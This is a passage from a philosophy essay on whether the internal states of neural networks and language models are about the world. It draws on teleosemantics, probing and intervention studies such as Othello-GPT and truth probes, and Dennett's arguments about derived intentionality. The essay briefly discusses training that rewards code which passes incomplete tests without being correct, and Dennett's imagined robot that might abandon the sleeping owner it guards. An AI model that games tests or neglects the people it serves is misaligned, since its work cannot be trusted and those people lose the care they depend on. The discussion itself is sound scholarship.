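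In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a theory like Millikan's to an algorithm of this kind. The algorithm is Word2Vec, according to Umeå University's notice for his talk of the same title. He concludes that an embedding describes facts about the contexts in which a word appears. He also classifies embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for ones that both describe something and direct an action. A bee's dance, for example, describes where nectar is and sends other bees there. The systematic offsets between vectors support his reading, because a change from one vector to another corresponds to a change in the contexts described.

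Mallory's conclusion fits Word2Vec, since the rest of the network uses the vector for "dog" only to predict the words around "dog". If dogs started to miaow but people went on writing that they bark, the vector would be just as useful for this. A modern language model begins with similar vectors but then recalculates them many times in context, and its developers usually fine-tune it too. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, distinguishes the content stored in a network's weights from the content of its activations. Even if the stored vector for "dog" is about how people use the word, an activation produced while the model processes "the dog next door has bitten someone" could be about something else.

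In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) also favours text, but he bases his conclusion on how the networks compute. He argues that language models are models of their training texts, not of human linguistic abilities. Even if a whole network is a model of its texts in this sense, some of its states could still have the function of tracking other things.

### When raters are wrong

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies teleosemantics to pre-training and fine-tuning and concludes that neither produces states about the world. It argues that a pre-trained model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's judgements of the model's answers.

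Suppose raters judge answers to 1,000 questions and reward any answer that agrees with their beliefs. Those beliefs are true for 900 of the questions and false for the other 100.

| Questions | Rewards for a state that tracks the raters' beliefs | Rewards for a state that tracks the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 900 on which the raters are right | 900 | 900 |
| 100 on which the raters are wrong | 100 | 0 |
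| Total | 1,000 | 900 |

A model that agrees with its raters gets its reward even if they believe something false. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters' belief is only a nearer cause of the reward, in the way that light is a nearer cause of a frog's visual state than the fly is, and few people conclude that the frog's state is about light. But if the right pattern of light reaches the frog's eye and there is no fly, the frog gets no food. The model's success depends on the raters' beliefs as the frog's depends on the fly, so the beliefs correspond to the fly, not the light.

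The facts help explain the rewards, since the raters presumably believe most of the 900 truths because they are true. That would satisfy a theorist who requires only some link to the world in the network's training history. But a theorist who identifies a state's content with whatever best explains success would favor the raters' beliefs, because they explain all 1,000 rewards and the facts explain only 900.

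The result also depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. If all 100 mistakes are random slips of attention, nothing in a question predicts them, so no state can track them. The best a model can do is always give the true answer and lose 100 rewards. If 60 of the mistakes are common misconceptions and 40 are slips, a model that learns the misconceptions can earn 960 rewards. Training therefore favours false beliefs over the truth only where the falsehoods are predictable. People who share a culture and textbooks will have many predictable false beliefs, which seriously limits the argument from post-training.

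On subjects where the raters made no mistakes, the rewards don't distinguish states that track the world from states that track the raters' beliefs. A state that helped the model answer questions about capital cities, for example, would have received the same reward in either case. The same problem arises for a frog in a pond where every small dark moving thing is a fly. Bergman accepts that the frog's history leaves the content of its state partly undecided, and one could accept this about the model too. Williams offers some support for the view that the model's states track the world. He argues that tuning with human feedback selects against unsuitable answers because of what they mean, and a false answer to a factual question is unsuitable in this sense. But whether an answer is treated as unsuitable still depends on how the rater sees it.

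Cojocariu objects more broadly that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that had to feed and flee, and that it loses its force when selection depends on whether people find some language adequate. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, whereas a language model's training gets its connection to the world from the raters. This difference is real, but it may not prevent the model's states from being about the world. Children also learn many words from adults who approve or correct what they say, and their thoughts can still be about uranium. Cojocariu would answer that a child has encountered cats before learning the word "cat" and can attach the word to those encounters. His objection therefore depends on his view that only an organism's experience connects it to the world, not on how training selects.

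### Answers that a computer can check

Developers can also reward a model without asking anyone's opinion. Suppose each of the 1,000 questions is a request for a short program, and a computer runs each program on test inputs. Many people would expect Python to round 2.5 to 3, but its current version gives 2. If 100 of the tasks depend on facts like this, a state that tracks the popular belief leads to 900 rewards, and a state that tracks what Python does leads to 1,000. These numbers are the reverse of those in the rater example, because success now depends on what happens when the program runs.

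The tests may still be incomplete, and a program that works only for the test inputs gets the same reward as one that works for every input. Training might therefore keep some states because they help the network write programs that pass the tests, rather than because they help it write correct ones. Correct programs lose no reward unless the tests contain mistakes, whereas true answers lose reward when raters share a misconception.

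A proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if each step follows from the rules, sets an even stricter standard. But it checks only the form of the symbols, so it would accept the same proof if we reinterpreted every symbol in a way that fitted the rules, as we could reinterpret the adding machine's numerals. A state that helps a model find valid proofs might therefore track which statements follow from which, without being about prime numbers in particular. This matters less if mathematics concerns only structure, as some philosophers believe.

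These checks support content about programs and proofs, but not about dogs or Paris. For other subjects, events would have to determine the reward. For example, developers could score a model's weather forecasts with a rain gauge. The gauge would sometimes be wrong too, but its readings would depend on rain and not on anyone's beliefs about it.

### Cameras and robots

Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system's internal states to be about the world, because that depends on how training selected those states.

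CLIP, a 2021 model, has one network that turns images into vectors and another that turns captions into vectors. A training batch of 100 captioned images contains 100 correct image-caption pairs and 9,900 incorrect ones, and training makes the vectors more similar in the correct pairs and less similar in the others. Photographs of dogs causally link CLIP's states to dogs, but Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that those states are about dogs, because CLIP is trained only to match images with captions.

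This is hard to reconcile with their argument from pre-training. A dog in front of a camera affects the pixels, and it affects the caption because the photographer saw it. Tracking dogs is therefore an efficient way to match pixels with captions, just as tracking rain is an efficient way to connect 50 wordings with 40 continuations. If efficiency can give a text-only model states about what generated its text, it should be able to do the same for CLIP. A critic could equally say that CLIP tracks whatever people call "dog", since a photograph of a fox captioned "dog" counts as a match. The same objection applies to the dog detector discussed earlier, because its training rewarded agreement with labels people supplied.

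Other systems add vision to a language model that has already been trained. Flamingo, for example, connects an image network to a language model whose weights stay fixed. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, such a system inherits whatever content the language model had. The new connection links its states for words to its states for images but adds no link to the world.

They treat SayCan, a robot system from 2022, the same way. Its language model breaks a spoken request into simple steps, and separate software carries them out. If the robot drops a can, the language model's weights don't change. Training did not select the model's states for their effects on cans, so connecting the model to a robot gives those states no new content.

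Vision-language-action models, by contrast, take in images and instructions and produce a robot's movements, and developers train the whole system for physical tasks. Examples include RT-2, OpenVLA and, more recently, Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π series. In their 2026 commentary, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that at least some of these models' states persist because they help the system choose actions that achieve the intended result. If an activation that carries information about a cup's position is wrong by 3 centimetres, the gripper closes 3 centimetres away from the cup and the attempt fails, whatever anyone believes about where the cup is.

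The strength of this case depends on the training method. If developers reward the robot's own successful attempts, the cup's position directly affects which states training preserves. If they train the robot only to copy recorded movements, the error measures how far its output differs from the recording, so the robot is closer to a language model than its body suggests. The cup then matters only indirectly, because the people who made the recordings moved towards it and presumably discarded their failures.

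Many current systems combine a language model with a memory, a search tool and programs that it can run. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such a system belongs to the language model, to a component that makes plans, or to the whole system. They suggest that different components may get content from different histories. For instance, a planning component that developers trained on completed tasks might have states about files on a computer, while the language model that drafts its messages does not.

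### Content that fits no human concept

Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that a model's states are about something other than the three candidates so far. A model's training history and standards of success are unlike an animal's, so it may track features that matter for prediction or reward but that no human concept picks out.

The rater example suggests how this could happen. Suppose training keeps an activation because it occurs for statements that raters predictably accept, which include the 900 truths and the 60 predictable misconceptions but not the 40 slips. Engineers who compared the activation with a list of true and false statements would find a close match. They might label it "true" and count its response to a popular misconception as an error. But if the activation is about what raters predictably accept, the response is correct and the label is wrong.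 People can describe this content in a phrase, but other contents might depend on hundreds of features of the text, in proportions that suited only the training data.

This possibility makes it risky to give a state the nearest human label. It also creates a problem for the theory, because a theorist with enough freedom to invent strange contents could always find one that made every response of a state correct, and the disjunction problem would return. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that any good theory of content for neural networks must separate content from mere correlation, explain how errors are possible, identify the vehicles, and help predict what happens when engineers change a state. An unfamiliar content would have to meet the same conditions as a familiar one, so the theory would have to identify which responses were mistakes by the unfamiliar standard.

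## What experiments on trained networks show

Engineers can record every activation in a network, change any of them and run the network again, which nobody can do with a human brain. So they can test some claims about what a network's states track, instead of arguing only from how training works. But they first need to know what result would show that a state represents something.

### Information, use and error

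Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform its task.
- The activations can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

Suppose researchers train BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room," perhaps because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. They can check for information and misrepresentation as in the earlier example of plural subjects, by training a probe and then correcting the suspect activation. To check for use, they can change the activations so that the probe is less certain which words are nouns, and see whether BERT's judgements get worse.

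The changes must not affect other information, which is difficult because one vector carries information about many properties. If a change also damaged BERT's information about which words belong together, its judgements might get worse because of that damage.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a success or failure by itself. That may be reasonable for deciding when scientists should use the word "representation", but a theory of aboutness must allow for error. Harding's test for error, like the one for plural subjects, still needs a theory of content to supply the standard of correctness.

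### Why a successful probe shows so little

Let H be the uncertainty about a property before looking at the activations, and L the probe's average error on new inputs, both in bits. The activations carry at least H − L bits of information about the property. For example, if singular and plural subjects are equally common, H is 1 bit, so a probe with an error of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits. A good probe therefore shows that Harding's first criterion is met.

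But information is easy to find in a network's internal states. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, BERT's vectors contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. The network computes its vectors from the sentence, so it can't add information, and under this assumption it loses none. A powerful enough probe could therefore read the same property from the sentence itself.

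Researchers often use linear probes, which only calculate weighted sums of the activations. If a linear probe can extract a piece of information, that suggests the information is already in a usable form. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) uses the eye to show how information can be present without being in such a form. Signals from the retina carry information about which object a person sees, but the brain has to process them further before it can easily use that information.

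It still doesn't settle what a state is about, because a state can carry several pieces of information at once. Baker and colleagues give the example of a cell in the visual cortex that carries information about an edge in the image, about a boundary between two objects, and about part of a texture.

Interventions give better evidence, but that evidence depends on how researchers divide up the network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) warn that loose rules for mapping a network onto an algorithm may produce too many claims about representation. They give the example of two circuits that each take four bits. The first checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. The second checks only the first pair and computes the final answer directly from all four bits. No single part of the second circuit records whether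 the last pair matches, but a researcher can calculate this from two parts together. With enough freedom to combine parts, the researcher could describe the second circuit as if it were the first.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, not the board or the rules.

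On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that this is not enough to show that the network represents the board, because a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and itself compute the board position, using rules it learned in its own training.

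Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared those with the network's top eight predictions and counted every move that it wrongly included or left out. The network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered boards before the intervention and 0.12 after it. On a further 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

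The most revealing results come from the unreachable boards, which no legal list of moves can produce. In an ordinary game, the moves determine the position, so a state that tracks the position also tracks a fact about the moves. But the network's predictions followed the rules even for unreachable boards, so its later layers must respond to the position and not just to lists of moves they have learned.

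Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could reach 99.6% accuracy when trained to detect whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. The researchers could then flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding one vector to each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc, reducing the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

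This result helps to decide whether the network's state for a square represents the disc's colour or whose disc it is. A black disc may stay black for many moves, but the state for its square alternates between "mine" and "yours" as the turn passes. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so the amount of information can't settle which one the state represents. The form of the activations and the effect of changing them favour "mine" and "yours" over colour.

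*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the link between each move token and a square on the Othello board as a convention. Rotating the board 180 degrees leaves the opening position and the rules unchanged, so every legal list of moves would stay legal if "A1" named the opposite corner, H8, and the other names changed to match. The network's states fit both ways of naming the squares equally well. If a state is about the corner that players call A1, that must be because of how players use the name.

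In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that would align one model's activations with another's, without telling the algorithm which activations corresponded, and they report up to 99% accuracy. Because this method doesn't probe for the board, it avoids the worry that a probe has supplied the structure, and it shows that different models learn very similar structures. But two models could also share a structure that concerned only lists of moves. Yuan and Søgaard's plots, which recover the board's spatial layout from the models' activations, are more direct evidence that the models represent the board.

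*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that separate probes for each square miss shared structure, because squares and colours are distinct concepts. If the network combines a state for a square with a state for its owner, each part of its board state might have its own content.

### Places, dates and hidden processes

Othello is a closed world with strict rules, but Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence from an ordinary language model. In a 2024 study, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama 2's activations for the names of places and events, and the probes recovered coordinates and dates. The same directions in the activations worked for cities and landmarks, and changing the prompt made little difference. Some individual neurons reliably tracked place or time.

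In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, models became worse at naming a city's country after an intervention on the city's coordinates, which suggests that models also use such states. Neither study separates geography from statistics about text. Writers who mention Lyon probably mention Grenoble more often than Oslo, so a record of which names occur together would already roughly resemble a map.

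Shai and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial data, so they knew exactly what process had produced the tokens. For example, the data might come from a machine with three hidden states, each of which makes some letters more likely than others. An observer who sees only the letters can assign a probability to each hidden state and revise it after every letter. Shai and colleagues found these probabilities laid out geometrically in the networks' activations, even when the possible probabilities formed a fractal. The activations also contained information about letters beyond the next one.

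Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that networks can form hypotheses about the unseen causes of their input. However, the observer's probabilities also summarize the past very well for predicting future letters, so the activations might be about the machine's hidden state or about the letters to come. If two different machines produced the same letters with the same probabilities, a network could not use the letters to tell which machine produced them.

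### Good predictions from piecemeal rules

A network that predicts accurately may not rely on a single coherent model. In the second half of an Othello game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares may be legal moves by then, so simpler rules could be enough. But flipping discs late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network therefore apparently has more than one way of finding legal moves.

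Later research gives a mixed picture. According to Millière and Buckner, a 2024 study concluded that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local, sometimes conflicting rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees to identify neurons that follow such rules. It also accepts that the network first updates a model of the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

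Vafa and colleagues (2024) devised stricter tests of coherence, based on a theorem about formal languages. If two lists of moves lead to the same position with the same player to move, a network that tracks positions should predict the same legal moves after both. They found that models that did well on existing tests could still vary in coherence, and their results for city maps were negative. Yuan and Søgaard found a related weakness. Their models made illegal predictions 2.8% to 6.2% of the time when they had to generate two moves in a row, even after training on all the random games. With games by human players, the figure was 22% to 37%.

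These failures count against the claim that networks understand a domain as a whole, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that their internal states are about things in it. People judge distance from many separate cues, such as an object's apparent size and what it overlaps, and their visual states are still about distance. The failures would be stronger evidence if each rule led straight from a few moves to a prediction, because an intervention would then have no shared state to change. The Othello experiments found such shared states, but for city maps, poor coherence makes it less clear whether any state tracks a location.

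### Truth, common belief and familiar wording

Training on human ratings might select for states that track the truth, or for states that track what people believe. An experiment can distinguish these possibilities only by using statements for which the truth differs from what people believe. It also needs to control for words that usually occur together.

| Statement | True | Widely believed | Familiar combination of words |
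|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Norway | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |
| Bats are blind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Python rounds 2.5 to 2 | Yes | No | No |

A probe trained only on statements like the first two could learn to detect any of the three properties. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to recognise true statements and tested them on the negations of those statements. The probes did worse than chance. A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so these probes had learned to detect something that usually went with truth in the training examples but more often went with falsehood in the negations. For instance, a probe that responded to "Paris" and "France" occurring together would classify "Paris is not in France" as true.

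The engineers' label "truth" was therefore wrong for what these probes detected, though another activation might still track truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, be logically coherent, work the same way across subjects, and guide the model's output. The negation test checks coherence. But a state that tracked common beliefs could meet all four requirements fairly well, because most common beliefs are true and fit together. The statements about bats and Python are better tests of whether a state tracks truth or common belief. If a state had the same value for "Bats are blind" as for "Paris is in France", and changing it changed the model's answers to both, it would be more plausible that the state tracked what people accept.

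The opposite result would also need careful interpretation. Programmers have written about how Python rounds numbers, so a state that tracked expert opinion would classify the last statement correctly. A model trained only on text can't track a fact if no text contains evidence of it, although it might use evidence that writers recorded to infer a fact that none of them had noticed.

In 2025, researchers traced the steps of computation in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same internal features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, while language-specific parts handled the final translation. The features are therefore unlikely to be about particular English words. The result doesn't show whether they are about facts or about people's beliefs, since speakers of all three languages share many beliefs.

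In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) probed models of different sizes for states that represent different people's beliefs. Stories about false beliefs suit this purpose because they require a model to keep the facts separate from what a character believes. For example, a character may think her keys are in a drawer when someone has moved them. Success would show that a model can separate fact from belief within a story, but not that its states separate facts about the actual world from what its raters believe.

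### Reports of injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could report states that an experimenter had put into them. In one example, Lindsey made a concept vector by subtracting a model's activations for a control prompt from its activations for a prompt in capital letters. Lindsey then added the vector to the model's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. Without an injection, it reported nothing unusual. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey added the vector at a suitable layer and strength.

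The model reported an injected thought before it had written anything about shouting, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. Lindsey also requires a model to register a state as its own before describing it, but has only indirect evidence that the models did so.

The experiment gives good evidence about how the network uses a state. Text in capitals usually causes this state. The prompt contained none, yet the state affected the model's report in a way that fitted that cause. Another of Lindsey's experiments makes it harder to claim that such states are only about the next word. Models copied out a given sentence after being told to think about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations moved towards the vector for aquariums even though the sentence didn't mention aquariums.

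But a correct report doesn't independently establish what a state is about. Lindsey could grade the model's answers only because the prompts that produced the vectors had already supplied labels. In the example with capitals, the label named a feature of text, while the model described loudness, which writers often use capitals to convey. The model's report fits both, so it doesn't show which one the vector is about.

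The experiments also raise the possibility that some of a model's states are about its own states. Such a state's object could cause it without a human writer in between, so it would be easier to choose between near and far causes. In one test, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a vector for bread to the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. A state that compares an output with earlier activations might be useful in ordinary conversation, in which case training could select for it. A state that detected only injected vectors would more likely be a by-product, because such vectors don't normally occur in training.

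### Whether language models meet the main theories' conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein use many of these results to argue that language models have internal representations of the world. They take five conditions from different theories and argue that the models satisfy each of them.

| Condition on a state | Some of the evidence they cite |
|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Probes for the Othello board |
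| It helps cause behaviour | Interventions on the board state |
| It takes part in recognisable reasoning | States for place and time; a network that does arithmetic |
| Its structure matches the structure of what it represents | Studies of colour and direction |
| Selection shaped it | Training that reduces prediction error |

In one study of direction, experimenters gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1. After seeing examples labelled north and east, the model could also label positions in the south and west. It adapted even when the experimenters rotated the grids so that the usual labels no longer fitted. The examples connected a few of the model's states to positions, and its existing structure supplied the other connections.

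The weakness of this case is that the evidence comes from different systems, while a single state has to meet all of a theory's conditions. Othello-GPT's board states come closest to meeting all five, but the model doesn't process ordinary language. Goldstein and Levinstein also acknowledge negative results, including models that learned "A is B" but couldn't answer questions about "B is A". They accept that the conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner might partly meet some of them.

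Andre Curtis-Trudel and Preston Lennon are more sceptical. In the Conference on Philosophy of AI's *Book of Abstracts* (2025), they argue that neither probes nor interventions have found the right kind of representations in the most advanced language models. They are arguing against the claim that models have beliefs and desires, or at least robust precursors to them, because they have internal states with suitable contents. A state could be about a city's latitude without being part of any belief, so their doubts don't rule out simpler forms of aboutness. But Goldstein and Levinstein make the stronger claim that models have states that can be true or false. Curtis-Trudel and Lennon have the better position on that point, because the truth probes failed on negated statements. Still, the Othello and coordinate experiments make it hard to deny that networks have simpler states carrying information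 that the networks use.

### Experiments on training

Probes and interventions on a trained network give evidence about how it is now organised and how its states depend on its inputs. They would give the same results however the network had acquired its weights. Theories that appeal to selection also need evidence about why training produced a state, and a few experiments provide some.

Li and colleagues trained a second Othello network, with the same design, on games by expert players. They then measured how much changing each square's state reduced the probability of the predicted move. In the network trained on random legal moves, almost no squares mattered except those that made the move legal, while many others also mattered in the network trained on expert games. The difference in training therefore changed what the board states did. A teleosemanticist could say that both networks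 have states about the board, but training selected them for different uses.

Researchers can also examine a network at several points during training. In a 2023 study, Nanda and colleagues found that networks learning clock arithmetic first memorised examples and later developed a general method that places the numbers on a circle. Millière and Buckner describe a similar change in a 2025 study of a network that had to work out the values of variables in short programs. The network first used shallow rules and later learned to follow a chain of assignments, whichever variables and values were involved. Such evidence can show whether a state developed as the network's error fell, which helps to distinguish a selected function from a by-product.

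For a model trained only to predict text, even a complete record of training wouldn't show whether an internal state was selected to track rain or descriptions of rain, because its prediction error depends only on the text.

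## Whether a machine's functions are borrowed from its makers

People choose the text a language model learns from, decide which answers earn a reward, and put the finished model to use. If a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on these choices, the content seems to belong to those people. A dog detector's output would be about dogs only because its trainers wanted to find dogs. This objection is most damaging to teleosemantics, which bases content on function. People train networks deliberately, whereas a frog's fly detector got its function without anyone intending it.

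The objection assumes that the makers' wishes determine what an artefact is for, and philosophers dispute this even for simple tools. According to *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), some appeal to designers' intentions and others to users' goals and practices. Still others appeal to the role an item plays in a larger system, such as a spam filter's role in an email service, or to its history of selection and use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software among the candidates for artefacts, defined as objects that someone makes intentionally for a purpose. A network's program fits this definition better than the states that develop in training, because nobody wrote those states.

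### A vending machine's first day in Panama

Daniel Dennett's 1987 argument begins with a drinks machine that accepts quarters in the United States and quarter-balboas in Panama. Moving it from one country to the other changes what its accepting state is about, but nothing inside the machine.

Suppose the machine has served for ten years in the United States, and the first coin anyone inserts in Panama is a balboa. In Dennett's view, whether the machine has correctly detected a balboa depends on why it is there. If the local soft-drink company chose it for its ability to detect balboas, its first acceptance is correct. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once the company notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work. A counter that still includes all the American coins makes no difference.

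Fodor told Dennett that such cases were irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett thinks the same rules apply to people. If someone took a man called Jones, without his knowledge, to a planet where a different species looks just like horses, Jones might see one of these animals and think it was a horse. Fodor and Searle would say there must be a fact about whether he has a false belief about horses or a true one about the other species. Dennett thinks there may be no such fact beyond the best interpretation of what Jones's mental state is for.

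### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett then imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and plans to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The owner's children won't live long enough to look after the capsule, and a fixed building couldn't move out of the way of a new road. So the owner builds a robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find energy, recognise dangers, and compete or form alliances with robots that protect other sleepers. Since the owner is unconscious, the robot makes its own plans, learns from its errors and reports on its own internal states. It might spend a century on an unwise project, or another robot might persuade it to abandon its owner.

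If all artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot's states are about energy and danger only because its role is to protect its sleeping owner. But the biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't act quickly in their own interests, and evolution produced bodies and brains that can. People sometimes ignore those interests, for instance by choosing not to have children, just as the robot may neglect its owner. Dennett concludes that people have the same relation to their genes as the robot has to its owner. If that relation makes the robot's intentionality derived, human intentionality is derived too.

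Dennett accepts that genes don't design anything and that natural selection has no foresight, but he argues that natural selection can still favour a design for a reason without representing the reason. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make. He says that if anything has intentionality that comes from no further source, natural selection does. One could conclude either that all intentionality is derived or that there is nothing wrong with derived intentionality. Either way, a machine's states would not be second-rate merely because people made the machine.

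A drawback of accepting this argument is that it can leave a trait's function unsettled, because natural selection left no record of what it favoured each trait for. Where the evidence supports two functions equally well, Dennett thinks no deeper fact decides between them. He thinks the same is true of meanings. He imagines people who use the word "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes, which is methane. When they first encounter acetylene, they call it "glug" too. Neither their past behaviour nor chemistry determines whether the word covers only methane or similar gases as well, so Dennett thinks there is no answer to whether they have made a mistake.

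### Replies to Dennett

The comparison between the sleeper and the genes is the weakest step, because the sleeper had a purpose in mind and genes have no minds. If derived intentionality comes from minds that interpret a thing or assign it a use, natural selection can't make human thoughts derived. Someone who wants to keep the distinction can say that human thoughts and the robot both have a history, but only the robot had a designer.

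This reply preserves a difference between people and the robot, but it doesn't show that all the robot's content is derived. Suppose that in 2200 the robot finds a spring that didn't exist when its owner fell asleep, and one of its states begins to track how much water is left. The owner never assigned that state a use, and nobody is awake to interpret it. The owner's purposes explain why the robot keeps track of resources, but not why this state is about this spring.

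In correspondence with Dennett, Dretske said that people could build an artefact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation. On his view, functions that engineers plan in advance are merely assigned, however well the engineers anticipate the machine's surroundings. Once the machine has learned from those surroundings, its states can have functions of their own. Trained networks do better than vending machines by this standard, because their states develop through learning.

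Dennett objected that if learning can create functions during one animal's life, natural selection can create them over the history of a species. A newly hatched cuckoo has learned nothing, but it tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, and this behaviour plainly has a purpose. This is a good objection to Dretske's claim that no beliefs or concepts are innate. It doesn't affect his claim that an artefact's states could acquire their own functions by learning, which is the one that matters for networks.

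Kripke's 1982 discussion of plus and quus provides another reason for treating people differently from machines. Whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to do, but people seem to know directly that they mean plus. Kripke attributes the claim about people to an imagined speaker, though he expresses some sympathy with it. Dennett replies that anyone who thinks natural selection produced human minds must give up the idea that people have this special authority about what they mean. Most external theories already limit that authority. For example, Luke, the student who was misinformed about Peano, couldn't have discovered by introspection whom his word referred to. If direct knowledge of meaning is a problem for these theories, it is a problem for their account of people as well as machines.

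### Functions that come through an intention

Millikan's theory explains how a maker's intention can give an artefact a function. Many artefacts have functions for much the same reason hearts do. People kept copying hammers because earlier ones drove in nails, so driving in nails is their function. A new invention has no such ancestors, but it can get a function from whatever produced it, as a chameleon's new shade of brown does. The maker's intention produces the invention, and that intention's own function is to bring about what the maker intends. If someone builds a device to peel eggs and it only crushes them, peeling eggs is still its function.

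Millikan calls functions of this kind "derived", meaning only that an item gets its function from what produced it. A bee's new dance has a derived function, though nobody assigned it one. Intentions are therefore causes in an artefact's history, as mutations and learning are in an animal's, with no special power to confer functions by decree. An artefact can also have functions from more than one source. Developers might intend a network to summarise letters, while training preserves one of its states because the state tracks dates.

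The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* traces this history back from a language model. Gradient descent shaped the model, people devised gradient descent, and evolution shaped people. The post suggests that if purposes always come from earlier purposes, all intentionality will look derived, and it questions whether the distinction between original and derived is useful. One commenter would keep the distinction but apply it to each step separately, since a process that someone starts deliberately can produce another that nobody intended. This fits training, because developers deliberately set up the algorithm but not the state that tracks dates.

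### Parts that nobody designed

Engineers usually don't know what the units in a large network do, and Hurshman argued in 2024 that this prevents the engineers' intentions from giving those units functions. On Hurshman's view, engineers could intend a component to do something only if they had beliefs about how it works, and in an opaque network they have none. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, explains this reasoning and opposes it. If Hurshman is right, the original objection is weaker, because a component can't borrow its function from intentions its makers never had.

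*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* argues that people's intentions can give a system's components functions indirectly, through what it calls "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, whether or not anyone knows the component exists.

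The abstract's example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. A 2017 study found that certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but according to the abstract, forming them was still the minerals' function because this helped the concrete do what its builders wanted. In the same way, a unit in a chatbot that people use to answer factual questions could have the function of carrying information about capital cities. If it carried the wrong information, it would fail to perform that function, and so it would misrepresent.

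The concrete shows that a part can serve a purpose without anyone knowing how, but it doesn't support deployment functions over selected ones. If Roman builders kept using the recipe because their harbour walls lasted, the minerals were also there because of the plates they formed, and a historical theory would give them the same function. A better test would be a batch that builders mixed by accident and used for a single wall. Its minerals would have a deployment function as soon as the builders used it, but no selected function, because no earlier success would explain why they were there.

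### A network that changes jobs

Suppose a fire service trains a network to find thatched roofs in aerial photographs. A charity then uses it, without further training, to find poor households, because most thatched houses in the district belong to poor families. The following table uses invented numbers to divide 1,000 houses by whether the network's output unit fires.

| Houses | Number | Does the unit fire? | If it is about thatched roofs | If it is about poor households |
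|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thatched, poor | 180 | Yes | Correct | Correct |
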